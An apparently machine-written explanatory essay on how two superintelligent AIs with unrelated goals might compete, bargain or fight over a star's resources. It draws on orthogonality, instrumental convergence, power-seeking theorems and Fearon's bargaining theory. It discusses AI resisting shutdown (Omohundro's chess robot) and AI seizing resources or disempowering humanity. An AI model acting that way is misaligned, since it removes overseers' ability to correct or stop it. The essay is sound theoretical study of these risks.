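# Conflict between AI systems with mutually alien goals: paperclip maximisers and terraforming machines

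## Two machines with unrelated goals

Powerful AI systems may one day have to deal with one another as well as with people, and their goals may have nothing in common. Decision theory, the economics of bargaining and the philosophy of artificial intelligence all bear on how such machines would treat each other. For example, two machines might reach the same star at about the same time. One turns matter into as many paperclips as it can. The other takes planets apart and uses the pieces to build orbiting habitats full of plants. Neither machine objects to what the other makes, but the star has a limited number of planets, and iron used for paperclips can't also be used for the frame of a habitat.

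### Where the two machines come from

The machine that writers on AI now call the paperclip maximiser was introduced by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists ways in which a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. One is that it need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist every attempt to change it. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He also thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly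 have no rival and be able to thwart any attempt to stop it, so a second machine at the same star is an addition to his thought experiment.

The habitat builder is based on the greenfly, terraforming machines of human origin in the Revelation Space stories of the British novelist Alastair Reynolds. The greenfly copy themselves, break up planets and turn the debris into millions of orbiting habitats full of vegetation. In the short story "Galactic North" (1999), they escape all control and overrun human space. They are a useful comparison for the paperclip maximiser because people like gardens, so the product is not absurd, and the disaster comes from the quantity. The comparison assumes, as Reynolds did not need to, that the greenfly act together as one agent whose goal is to make as many living habitats as possible.

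### Goals, utility functions and maximisers

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve the final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does. The paperclip maximiser seeks iron and electricity only to make paperclips, so it would stop seeking either if it found a better way to make them without it.

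Naming a goal does not yet settle what a machine does when it is unsure of the results. For that it needs a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The paperclip maximiser's utility function, U, could simply be the number of paperclips that ever exist. To judge a plan π, the machine multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and adds up the results:

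E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose one plan yields 100 paperclips for certain and another gives an even chance of 300 or none. The expected values are 100 and 150, so the maximiser chooses the second. Saying it "wants" paperclips is shorthand for this calculation, which has no term for greed, hostility or fear.

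The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect an advanced machine to work like this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference lecture. He relied on a theorem from economics, which holds that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation, losing resources with no gain by its own standards. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, burning fuel. He argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would find such flaws and remove them before a competitor could exploit them.

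Bostrom (2012) was less convinced, arguing in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. Both points seem right, but a machine that shares a star with a capable rival has a stronger reason to correct its beliefs than a machine alone, which can tolerate some incoherence.

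Both machines are idealisations. No known AI system is a paperclip maximiser or anything like the greenfly. Bostrom argued in the 2003 paper that a superintelligence would keep its top goal, but he applied the argument only to a machine with a definite, clearly identified one. He added that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal, and that the same could be true of a machine. The idealisation is useful because if two agents differ only in their final goals, any conflict between them must come from those goals and the world they share.

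### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

A machine intelligent enough to cross interstellar space would not necessarily see paperclips as pointless or gardens as worthwhile. The standard argument for this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which an agent can use to pursue any goal. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may soon make itself so.

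The main objection, from moral philosophy, is that a sufficiently intelligent machine might reason its way out of pursuing paperclips if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them. Bostrom replied that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to fully grasp such facts. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but his indifference doesn't make him worse at planning.

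This reply defends the thesis by limiting it to a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom said explicitly that the thesis does not imply that every combination of goal and intelligence is easy to build, though he thought a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human values. Armstrong defended a still narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical models and as physically possible machines. These arguments do not establish how likely machines with alien goals are to arise, but they leave no assurance that such machines are impossible, or that the paperclip maximiser and the greenfly would come to agree by thinking harder.

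The two machines may still pursue their goals by similar means. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. Bostrom's wording is more cautious. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people don't need to have in order to do something routinely, such as filing a tax return.

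Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied this reasoning to a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power and money would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire both. It would also resist being made to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Likewise, each machine at the star would by default guard its own goal against the other's influence, although both authors described unusual cases in which an agent would gain by changing its goal.

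Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI, limits the thesis to the default or the majority of cases. A machine told to make paperclips without superconductors will not build superconductors, however useful they are to everyone else. A strategy also doesn't count as convergent just because it helps, since another may work better. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. The article applies this test to trading with people and respecting their property. Trade would yield more paperclips than doing nothing, but if an unopposed machine could make vastly more by ignoring property altogether, respect for property is not convergent. This argument depends heavily on the machine being unopposed. With the greenfly on the next planet, ignoring property becomes less advantageous, and the answer may change.

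### Shared, opposed and mutually alien goals

Two agents share goals when every outcome that is better for one by its own standard is also better for the other. Two paperclip maximisers share goals if each counts all paperclips, whoever made them. If each counts only the paperclips it made itself, they do not share goals, and their identical design gives them no reason to help each other.

Two goals are opposed when one side's gain is by definition the other's loss. The opposite of a paperclip maximiser is a machine that minimises the number of paperclips. If the maximiser's utility function is U, the minimiser's is −U, and no change of circumstances could reconcile them. Moving them to opposite ends of the galaxy would not help, since each one's utility would still depend on what the other did there.

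The paperclip maximiser and the greenfly have mutually alien goals. The maximiser's utility function does not include habitats and the greenfly's does not include paperclips, so neither machine values or disvalues the other's success for its own sake. Whether they get in each other's way depends entirely on their circumstances. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of the meeting. In one, paperclips need only iron and habitats need only ice, and the star has 10 units of each. In the other, both products need iron, and the star has 10 units of it in all. Each pair of numbers gives the units that end up in paperclips, then those that end up in habitats. A fight destroys four units, two from each side.

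| What happens at the star | Different materials | Same material |
|---|---|---|
| Only the paperclip maximiser takes matter | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Only the greenfly take matter | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Both take matter and leave each other alone | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Both take matter and fight | 8, 8 | 3, 3 |

When the machines need different materials, the paperclip maximiser gets its 10 units whether the greenfly are busy or idle, and a fight could only leave it worse off. If they need the same material, the peaceful outcomes all add up to 10, so every unit one machine gains is a unit the other loses. Scarcity has put them in conflict over how to divide the iron, even though their utility functions haven't changed.

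Even then they remain better placed than true opposites, because both prefer 5, 5 to 3, 3. A paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser have nothing to negotiate about, because whenever the maximiser prefers one outcome to another, the minimiser prefers the reverse. If a fight would destroy something that two rivals with alien goals could both use, they can bargain over how to share it.

Two such machines would probably need mostly the same things. Diamonds and paperclips, Arbital's example, have almost nothing in common, but making either in quantity takes energy. Bostrom added that mature technology could process basic resources to serve almost any goal. Even an agent with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made them properly, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. Researchers have since built formal models of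 resource seeking to find out how general this tendency is.

### Competition, costly conflict and war

People often use these three terms interchangeably, but the theory depends on distinguishing them. Two agents compete when they seek the same scarce thing, so that more for one leaves less for the other. The machines might compete without violence, by racing to claim planets. Omohundro expected rational systems to hurry, since whoever gets a resource first can use it for longer and keep others from using it.

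Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. In the table, 3, 3 is costly conflict whenever 5, 5 was available. The machines could reach 3, 3 without fighting. If they split the iron evenly and each used two units to build walls and sentries that were never attacked, each would still end up with three units.

War is the use of force by both sides to destroy, seize or disable what the other holds. It is usually, but not always, a costly conflict. Suppose the paperclip maximiser is so much stronger that it destroys the greenfly without losing anything, however hard they resist. The maximiser gets a payoff of 10 and the greenfly get 0. The maximiser prefers no other outcome, so this war does not meet the definition of a costly conflict. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for a system to get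 resources from others, and a maximiser would choose among them by expected utility alone.

Bostrom's best-known arguments mostly concern a machine that, like that easy winner, faces no serious rival. He said that an agent competing with others of similar powers might not find expansion worthwhile, and that a late starter might find every accessible resource already taken. He also wrote that when a superintelligence cannot rule out powerful rivals, its convergent reasons are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

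## Why unrelated goals produce rivalry over resources

The paperclip maximiser and the greenfly clash over iron because both need it to make their products. How often machines with other goals would clash is a separate question. Omohundro and Bostrom argued, only verbally, that most agents would gather whatever resources they could reach. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned those arguments into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, particularly to answer critics who expected a powerful machine to ignore any part of the universe it didn't care about.

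### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model has a single agent and a universe divided into a finite number of regions, which could be planets, moons or patches of empty space. At each time step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it, so events in one region don't directly change another.

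The agent's stock of resources connects the regions. At each step the agent divides the stock among the regions, and the share it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, leave them intact or produce new ones. Doing nothing is always possible and uses no resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares used "resources" broadly enough to include a smelter, since it lets the agent turn ore into iron. They represented space travel by giving the agent no effective action in a distant region until it has used the resources the journey requires.

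The agent gives each region's state a number and adds the numbers up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent judges every feasible plan only by the final state of the universe it would produce, and carries out the plan with the highest total. It knows exactly what each plan will lead to, so it doesn't weigh probabilities.

An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. A machine that counts paperclips everywhere is indifferent to very few regions, since almost any place could hold a paperclip. Suppose instead that the maximiser counts only the paperclips on its home planet, and that the greenfly have built their habitats around a distant moon. Nothing that happens at the moon changes the maximiser's utility, so one might expect it to leave the moon alone.

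An AI that is indifferent to the moon still won't leave it alone if the moon offers a useful "cheap lunch". This is a plan, carried out within one region, that may use some resources but causes no lasting loss of resources and eventually yields new ones. Solar panels are the standard example, because they take a lot of energy to make but later collect more. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's main plan if it uses only resources that the main plan doesn't need in other regions.

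The first theorem is weak. If a region to which the agent is indifferent contains a compatible cheap lunch, at least one of the agent's best plans includes some productive action there. The agent loses nothing by taking the cheap lunch, but it may have an equally good plan that doesn't.

Under the second theorem, the agent no longer has that freedom. If the proceeds of the cheap lunch would let it achieve more utility elsewhere than it could without any of the region's resources, every optimal plan takes something from the region. Suppose the maximiser can make 100 paperclips without the moon's energy and 130 with it, and gives the moon a fixed value, c, whatever happens there. A plan that spares the moon is worth at most 100 + c, and the plan that uses its energy is worth 130 + c. Because c is the same in both cases, no plan that spares the moon can be optimal.

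The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree. If the best and worst states of the moon differ by at most Δu in the agent's utility, the agent still uses the moon's resources whenever the plan they make possible elsewhere is worth more than u + Δu. With a Δu of 20, the maximiser takes the energy, because 130 exceeds 120. With a Δu of 40, the threshold rises to 140, and the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. The maximiser might still do so if the damage to the moon were slight by its own standard.

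The second and third theorems guarantee at least one productive action in the region, which could be as small as digging up a shovelful of ore. They don't guarantee total destruction. To show how far an agent might go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s, with each region weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

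If one region has a weight of zero and the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the worthless region, or all but one. Any plan that leaves two of them unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains somewhere the agent cares about, the agent could burn one of the spare bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no such 0 remains, the agent must have burned a bit in one of the other regions, and it would have done better to burn a worthless one.

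Even if the region has a positive weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and burns every other bit or sets it to 1. An agent can value a place highly without valuing the goals of whoever lives there. For example, a maximiser that also counted paperclips on the moon would have a reason to cover the moon with them, which is no better for the greenfly than mining it.

### Trade, force and the missing second agent

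Some writers had expected intelligent machines to behave well because cooperation pays. Waser argued in 2008 that trade and collaboration are themselves convergent instrumental goals, and Hall had suggested a year earlier that powerful systems would act ethically to reap the gains from trade. In the model, an agent does trade, but only as long as trade brings it more than it could get by force or other means:

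gain from trade > resources seized − cost of seizing them

Suppose the greenfly offer the maximiser a deal worth 10 units of energy. A raid would bring in 30 units but use 25, for a net gain of 5, so the maximiser accepts the deal. If better weapons cut the energy needed for the raid to 5 units, the net gain rises to 25 and the maximiser attacks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that Waser's view holds only while the machine is not much more powerful than its trading partner. They were writing about machines and people, but the same comparison between trading and raiding applies to any partner.

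They used a similar comparison against Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They replied that an agent has no reason to spare a region just because there are larger supplies elsewhere, since it can take both. It would spare a region it is indifferent to only if taking the resources there would use up more than it gained. This reply is right about the long run, but it assumes the agent can act everywhere at once. A machine with a limited number of spacecraft has to decide where to send them first, and it could leave a resource-poor, well-defended moon alone for a long time.

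The model's largest omission is a second agent that plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model can handle other agents only by assuming that the first agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions, whether or not a region is inhabited. Any resistance from the greenfly is then a fixed fact about the moon, like its gravity. Real greenfly would choose their defences based on what they expected the maximiser to do, and the maximiser would choose its plan based on what it expected them to do, so neither prediction could be made first. The model therefore supports the claim that each machine has a reason to want what the other holds, but it can't settle whether either would act on that reason against a rival that anticipates the move.

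### Two agents on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, reported part of a series of experiments in which two agents with unrelated goals really did share a world. It was a very small world. They measured how good a position was for an agent with a quantity called POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, which they adapted from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. A state's POWER is the average value an agent could achieve from there over many possible goals. For a single agent the formula is

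POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives every state a number, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step away count γ times as much as a reward now. E is the average over many reward functions drawn at random. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent already has that reward and power concerns what it can reach next. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

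In a simple case, an agent can move to any one of n places and then stay there, and each place has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The POWER of the agent's starting point is then n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one place, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. More options make it more likely that one suits whatever goal the agent turns out to have.

The first two-agent experiment used a three-by-three grid. The agents could share a cell, so there were 81 joint states. One agent represented a human and learned slowly, while the other represented a powerful AI and learned fast. For each of many reward functions, the slow agent learned its best policy, or rule for choosing moves, while the fast agent moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze that policy and trained the fast agent against it. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER in every joint state.

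When the agents always had identical rewards, their POWERs were identical. When their rewards were independent, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, so states that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The slow agent did best when it stood in the centre, where it had the most moves available, and the fast agent was in a corner. The fast agent's POWER barely depended on where the slow agent stood.

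Harris and Suo then mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards in some draws and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. That figure depends on how they mixed the cases and shouldn't be carried over to other settings. Still, on this grid, the agents' goals had to overlap somewhat to offset the conflict over means.

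This result has limits. The slow agent never adapted to the fast one, and the fast one had perfect information about its opponent's policy. Harris and Suo chose this setup to model a machine that learns far faster than people do. It also avoids a technical problem, because if both agents respond to each other, there may be several stable outcomes and no single value for POWER. But the paperclip maximiser and the greenfly might well be equals, and the experiment provides little evidence about equals. The agents also did not fight; the negative correlation means that they would rank positions differently, which gives them something to fight about.

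A less obvious limit is that each reward depended on both agents' positions, so when one agent moved, the other faced a different set of rewards. The random draw alone could make an agent prefer its neighbour to be in the top left corner. Mutually alien goals don't work like that, since the paperclip maximiser has no preference of its own about where the greenfly are. The two agents on the grid were competing over a joint position that neither fully controlled, which is only loosely similar to competing over scarce iron.

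In the follow-up, Harris and Suo moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells. They compared a rule that let the agents pass through each other, as before, with one that stopped them from occupying the same cell, so that each could block the other. The agents' rewards were independent under both rules. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| Discount factor | Agents pass through each other | Agents block each other |
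|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Physical contact made short-sighted agents less opposed. Standing next to each other took away moves from both, so they shared an interest in keeping their distance. Contact made far-sighted agents more opposed, because the fast agent could trap the slow one in a dead-end corridor, and the fast agent's POWER was highest in exactly the states where it had that chance. Trapping is no use to an agent that barely values the future, and the effect appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9.

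Machines that convert whole solar systems would have to be patient, so the second row is more relevant, and its result is not reassuring. However, that result comes from a single maze. Harris and Suo said that their conclusions rested on anecdotal examples and that they were still a long way from fully characterising the effect.

### Do most goals lead to a search for power?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved their theorems for a rather special world, one divided into separate regions whose utilities add up. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objected that results with such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. He worked instead with decision trees, diagrams of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. He counted an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries,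 or probability distributions over outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goal, he drew its utility function at random without favouring any outcome in advance.

Part of the original idea still holds under this analysis. If one position offers every lottery available at another, plus others, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the wider one. If the wider position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a machine that survives can still do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

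Real choices, however, tend to open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes should choose A, where it can rule out the bad one, because in B its chance of a good result is only 5/6. An agent that wants just one of the four should choose B, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2, compared with 1/3 in A. Tarsney used a general version of this example to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with an unknown goal would probably choose.

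A machine could face the same kind of choice at the star. It might use its iron for defences that make its destruction very unlikely, or for an expedition with a small chance of an enormous gain. An observer who didn't know the machine's goal couldn't tell which of these would count as power for it.

Tarsney thought that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to an agent with almost any goal. It may predict little in a world of many comparable powers, where seeking more power is risky and rules out some things an agent might want. A machine that could remove its only rival at the star would be close to the first situation, unlike one evenly matched with its rival.

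This objection matters less when the goals are known, because we can predict that a paperclip maximiser will want iron without a theory of random agents. It matters more to the machines themselves, since each may not know at first what the other is trying to do.

Tarsney also pointed out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. In his example, some friends ordering a pizza together all like mushrooms and green peppers. If any of them asked for something else, the others would go along with it, so each has complete power over the pizza. He thought that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, since one can secure its preferred outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. He left it to future work to identify when agents would seek to disempower one another. The machines at the star want different things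 and neither defers to the other, so his point about rivalrous power applies to them wherever an outcome affects both of their goals.

### Would an agent act on the reason?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he wrote, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. To support the fear that machines will permanently disempower humanity, one must show that many of them would pursue power to that extreme, not just that power would be useful to them.

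Thorstad had criticised Benson-Tilsen and Soares directly in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepted that an agent that cares nothing for a region will take its resources, but found this unsurprising, since he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He thought they needed to prove that agents which do care about people would strip the human region too. In the Bit Universe, the weight on each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the human region a large one. They could also cap the agent's utility or make it averse to risk.

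Both papers are about the danger to people, and the case changes when the region's occupants are other machines. The paperclip maximiser is indifferent to habitats by definition, so the point Thorstad regards as obvious is enough to support the argument for rivalry. Designers also have a clear motive to make a machine care about people, but far less motive to make it care about another machine's habitats. Even giving those habitats a large weight might not help much, because the agent in the Bit Universe rearranges the regions it values to suit itself. Thorstad's criticism does weaken any claim that such rivalry is likely, since that depends on how many future machines will resemble single-minded maximisers.

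Thorstad's more technical objections concern a theorem by Turner and colleagues about how many reward functions favour keeping options open. They inferred from it that most agents would resist shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad proposed replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either machines would enter, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe, or a clever machine would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, which means that counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

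The grid experiments seem open to a similar complaint. POWER also averages over random reward functions, so splitting one cell into ten copies with separate rewards would tend to raise the POWER of the cells around it without adding anything useful to the world. The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem because they start from one given utility function and make no claim about what most functions would favour. They also avoid Thorstad's objection that one can infer little about an agent with its actual values from facts about most rearrangements of those values. For a machine whose goal is already fixed, the relevant fact is whether more resources would serve that goal.

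He also cited the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argued that disempowering others can reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. If the greenfly are good at something the maximiser does badly, destroying them means losing the benefit of that skill, a loss that a count of captured iron would leave out. The regional model includes this loss in the gains from trade that the maximiser gives up, and a large enough advantage in force can still outweigh it.

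### When alien goals do not collide

Some goals can be fully satisfied. If the greenfly wanted exactly 1,000 habitats and already had them, no plan could improve on that, and under the second theorem they would have no reason to take anything more. This holds in a model without uncertainty, but greenfly that couldn't be certain of their count might keep spending resources on checking it, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also doubted that machines would be safe if they were built to accept any plan above a certain threshold of utility, because such a machine might pass the threshold by building a powerful maximiser to do the work.

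A goal can also have a ceiling that the agent approaches but never reaches. Suppose the maximiser's utility can't exceed 1, and each further thousand paperclips closes half of the remaining gap. After ten thousand paperclips, its utility is about 0.999. It could start a war that has a one in 500 chance of losing it everything and would otherwise bring it unlimited iron. Its expected utility from fighting is at most 0.998, so it doesn't fight. A maximiser that valued every paperclip equally would fight at the same odds if winning added more than about 0.2 per cent to its paperclips.

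The ceiling makes conquest less attractive, but the machine still cares about keeping what it has. Tarsney observed that an agent which finds most outcomes nearly ideal will especially want the power to prevent the few bad ones. Even a nearly satisfied maximiser therefore has a reason to arm itself if it sees the other machine as the most likely cause of a bad outcome.

Other goals don't collide, because they require different materials. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguished control over the resources people need from a more general kind of power, which is being well placed to reach one's goal whatever happens. They expected a capable machine to seek this general power, but whether that leads it to seize shared resources depends on its goal and abilities. Money, similarly, is useful for many purposes but not for becoming a Catholic monk. They wrote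 that a machine would be "very bad news" if it needed great quantities of a raw material that people also need. Control of one of Jupiter's moons, by contrast, might matter enormously to some machine but hardly at all to people.

Two machines that need different materials, such as iron and ice, would stay at peace only while neither had a use for the other's material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treated technology as a resource that converts some resources into others, and a machine that learned to fuel its smelters with ice would then have a use for ice. Both machines would also need energy, which might not cause conflict for a long time if sunlight were plentiful, but eventually each new collector could shade another.

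Finally, a contest may use up more resources than it gains. If the maximiser must use six units of iron to capture five, the theorems give it no reason to attack the moon. Distance can have the same effect when the journey uses up more than the cargo is worth. Neither machine needs goodwill to hold back, and each can still regard the other's territory as raw material that would take too much to collect. The greenfly could also make a raid a net loss by turning some of their own iron into defences, but this would leave less for habitats. How much iron they should divert depends on what they think the maximiser will do.

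## When rational machines would settle and when they would fight

The greenfly would need defences less if the two machines could agree on how to divide the iron. Both have a good reason to agree, since a war would destroy iron that either could use. States face the same choice and still go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why they don't reach a settlement that avoids the losses both sides know a war will bring. He set aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A paperclip maximiser fits these assumptions better than most governments do, because it has one goal and bears all of its losses itself.

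Fearon thought that several familiar explanations left the puzzle unsolved. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority that could punish an attacker. Anarchy means that nothing prevents the machines at the star from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would choose an option that harms both. Another explanation is that each side expects to gain more from a war than it loses. Even if that is true, both may still do worse than they would under some agreement.

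### The bargaining range

Let the star's iron count as 1. Under an agreement, the maximiser gets a share x and the greenfly get 1 − x. If the machines fight, the maximiser wins all the iron with probability p and otherwise gets none. War costs the maximiser a and the greenfly b, whoever wins. The expected values of fighting are:

Maximiser: p − a

Greenfly: (1 − p) − b

The maximiser prefers the agreement if x is greater than p − a. The greenfly prefer it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both therefore prefer any agreement for which

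p − a < x < p + b

This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from war. If the maximiser would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7 for the maximiser's share. Greater strength moves the range without closing it. A maximiser certain to win would still accept any share above 0.9, because fighting would leave it with only 0.9. The greenfly would have nothing to offer only if the maximiser were certain to win and would lose nothing in the fighting, like the easy win in the earlier example.

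Fearon illustrated the result with two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Where they settle within the range depends on how they bargain. If the maximiser can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for 0.7 and the greenfly will gain almost nothing from peace. If the greenfly make the offer, the maximiser will get about 0.5. Either way, they will avoid war as long as both know the odds of winning and the resources a war would consume.

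The calculation so far assumes that each machine's utility rises linearly with its share of the iron. The maximiser therefore values a certain half of the iron as much as an even chance of getting all of it. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral. It doesn't value certainty itself, so the only benefit of peace is the 0.2 that war would have wasted.

An agent that dislikes risk gains more from settling. Suppose each machine's utility is the square root of its share, so that the first pieces of the star matter more to it than the last. With the same odds and the same costs in utility, the maximiser would settle for 25% of the iron and the greenfly for 9%, so both would accept any split that gives the maximiser between 25% and 91%. Fearon expected most leaders to be cautious in this way, because they want to keep their territory and power. Two machines that value every piece equally have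 less reason to make peace than two cautious governments with the same armies.

A taste for risk has the opposite effect. If each machine's utility is the square of its share, the maximiser needs at least 71% of the iron to prefer peace and the greenfly need at least 55%, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon compared a leader with this taste for risk to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many had existed. Even these machines could do better than war by holding a lottery with the same odds, since it would destroy nothing, but the loser would have to accept the result.

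### Private information

Now suppose the greenfly know how good their weapons are and the maximiser doesn't. It thinks there is a 70% chance that they are weak, with a 0.4 probability of winning a war, and a 30% chance that they are strong, with a 0.8 probability. Each side still loses 0.1 if they fight. Weak greenfly will accept a share of 0.3, while strong greenfly will fight if offered less than 0.7. The maximiser can make one offer, and the table gives the maximiser's expected share after any losses from war.

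| Offer to the greenfly | If they are weak | If they are strong | Average for the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | They accept: 0.7 | They fight: 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | They accept: 0.3 | They accept: 0.3 | 0.30 |

The maximiser makes the low offer, and war follows 30% of the time. This is rational because the gamble is worth more to it on average than certain peace. It would make the high offer only if it thought the greenfly were more than twice as likely to be strong as weak. Yet whenever war breaks out, both sides have missed a better outcome. Strong greenfly would have accepted 0.7, leaving the maximiser with 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it expects from war.

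The maximiser can't find out how strong the greenfly are by asking, because weak greenfly could gain 0.4 by claiming to be strong. Fearon proved a similar result for a model in which one side makes a demand without knowing how much the other would suffer in a war. Unless the first side chooses its demand at random, announcements that the other side can make without penalty change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

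A signal of strength is informative only if a weaker party would lose more than it gained by sending it. States mobilise troops or station them abroad partly to send such signals, but these actions can bring war closer. In the numerical example, a display of strength would have to take more than 0.4 from weak greenfly. Strong greenfly would have no reason to make such a display, because a maximiser convinced of their strength would offer them 0.7, which is what they could expect from fighting.

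Proving one's strength can also show an opponent how to counter it. Fearon's example was the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own recently reformed army. It might have won concessions by convincing the Russians that they had underestimated it, but explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

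Fearon argued that fully rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. Real decision-makers may also disagree because the problem is too complex for them, and Fearon suspected that this might be the more important cause among states. Machines with limited computing power could disagree for the same reason. Even machines that agree on the odds could misjudge each other, because the costs a and b are measured against the value of the prize. A maximiser that doesn't know what the greenfly are trying to build can't tell how much they would sacrifice for this star.

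*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, describes his conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares the outbreak of a particular war to a coin landing heads. In the example, an observer who knows as little as the maximiser can likewise calculate a 30% risk but can't predict whether this meeting will end in war.

### Agreements that would not last

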